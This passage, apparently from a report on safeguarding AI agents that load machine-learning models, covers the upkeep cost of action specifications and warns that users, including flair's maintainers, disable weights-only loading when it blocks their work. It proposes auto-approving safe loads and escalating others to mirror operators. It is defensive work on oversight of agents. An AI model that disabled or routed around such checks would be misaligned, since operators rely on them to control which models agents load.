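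The specification also needs upkeep. Digregorio and colleagues estimate that an experienced analyst needs between ten minutes and three hours to judge an unfamiliar action, and one to two working days to add a new framework. Their specifications worked unchanged across several versions of each framework, but a major redesign could trigger false alarms.

Users tend to switch off a restriction that blocks their work, as flair's maintainers did with weights-only loading. Operators can make this less likely by automatically allowing loads like command B and sending loads like C and D to the people who run the mirror. The agent can use an approved model while it waits.
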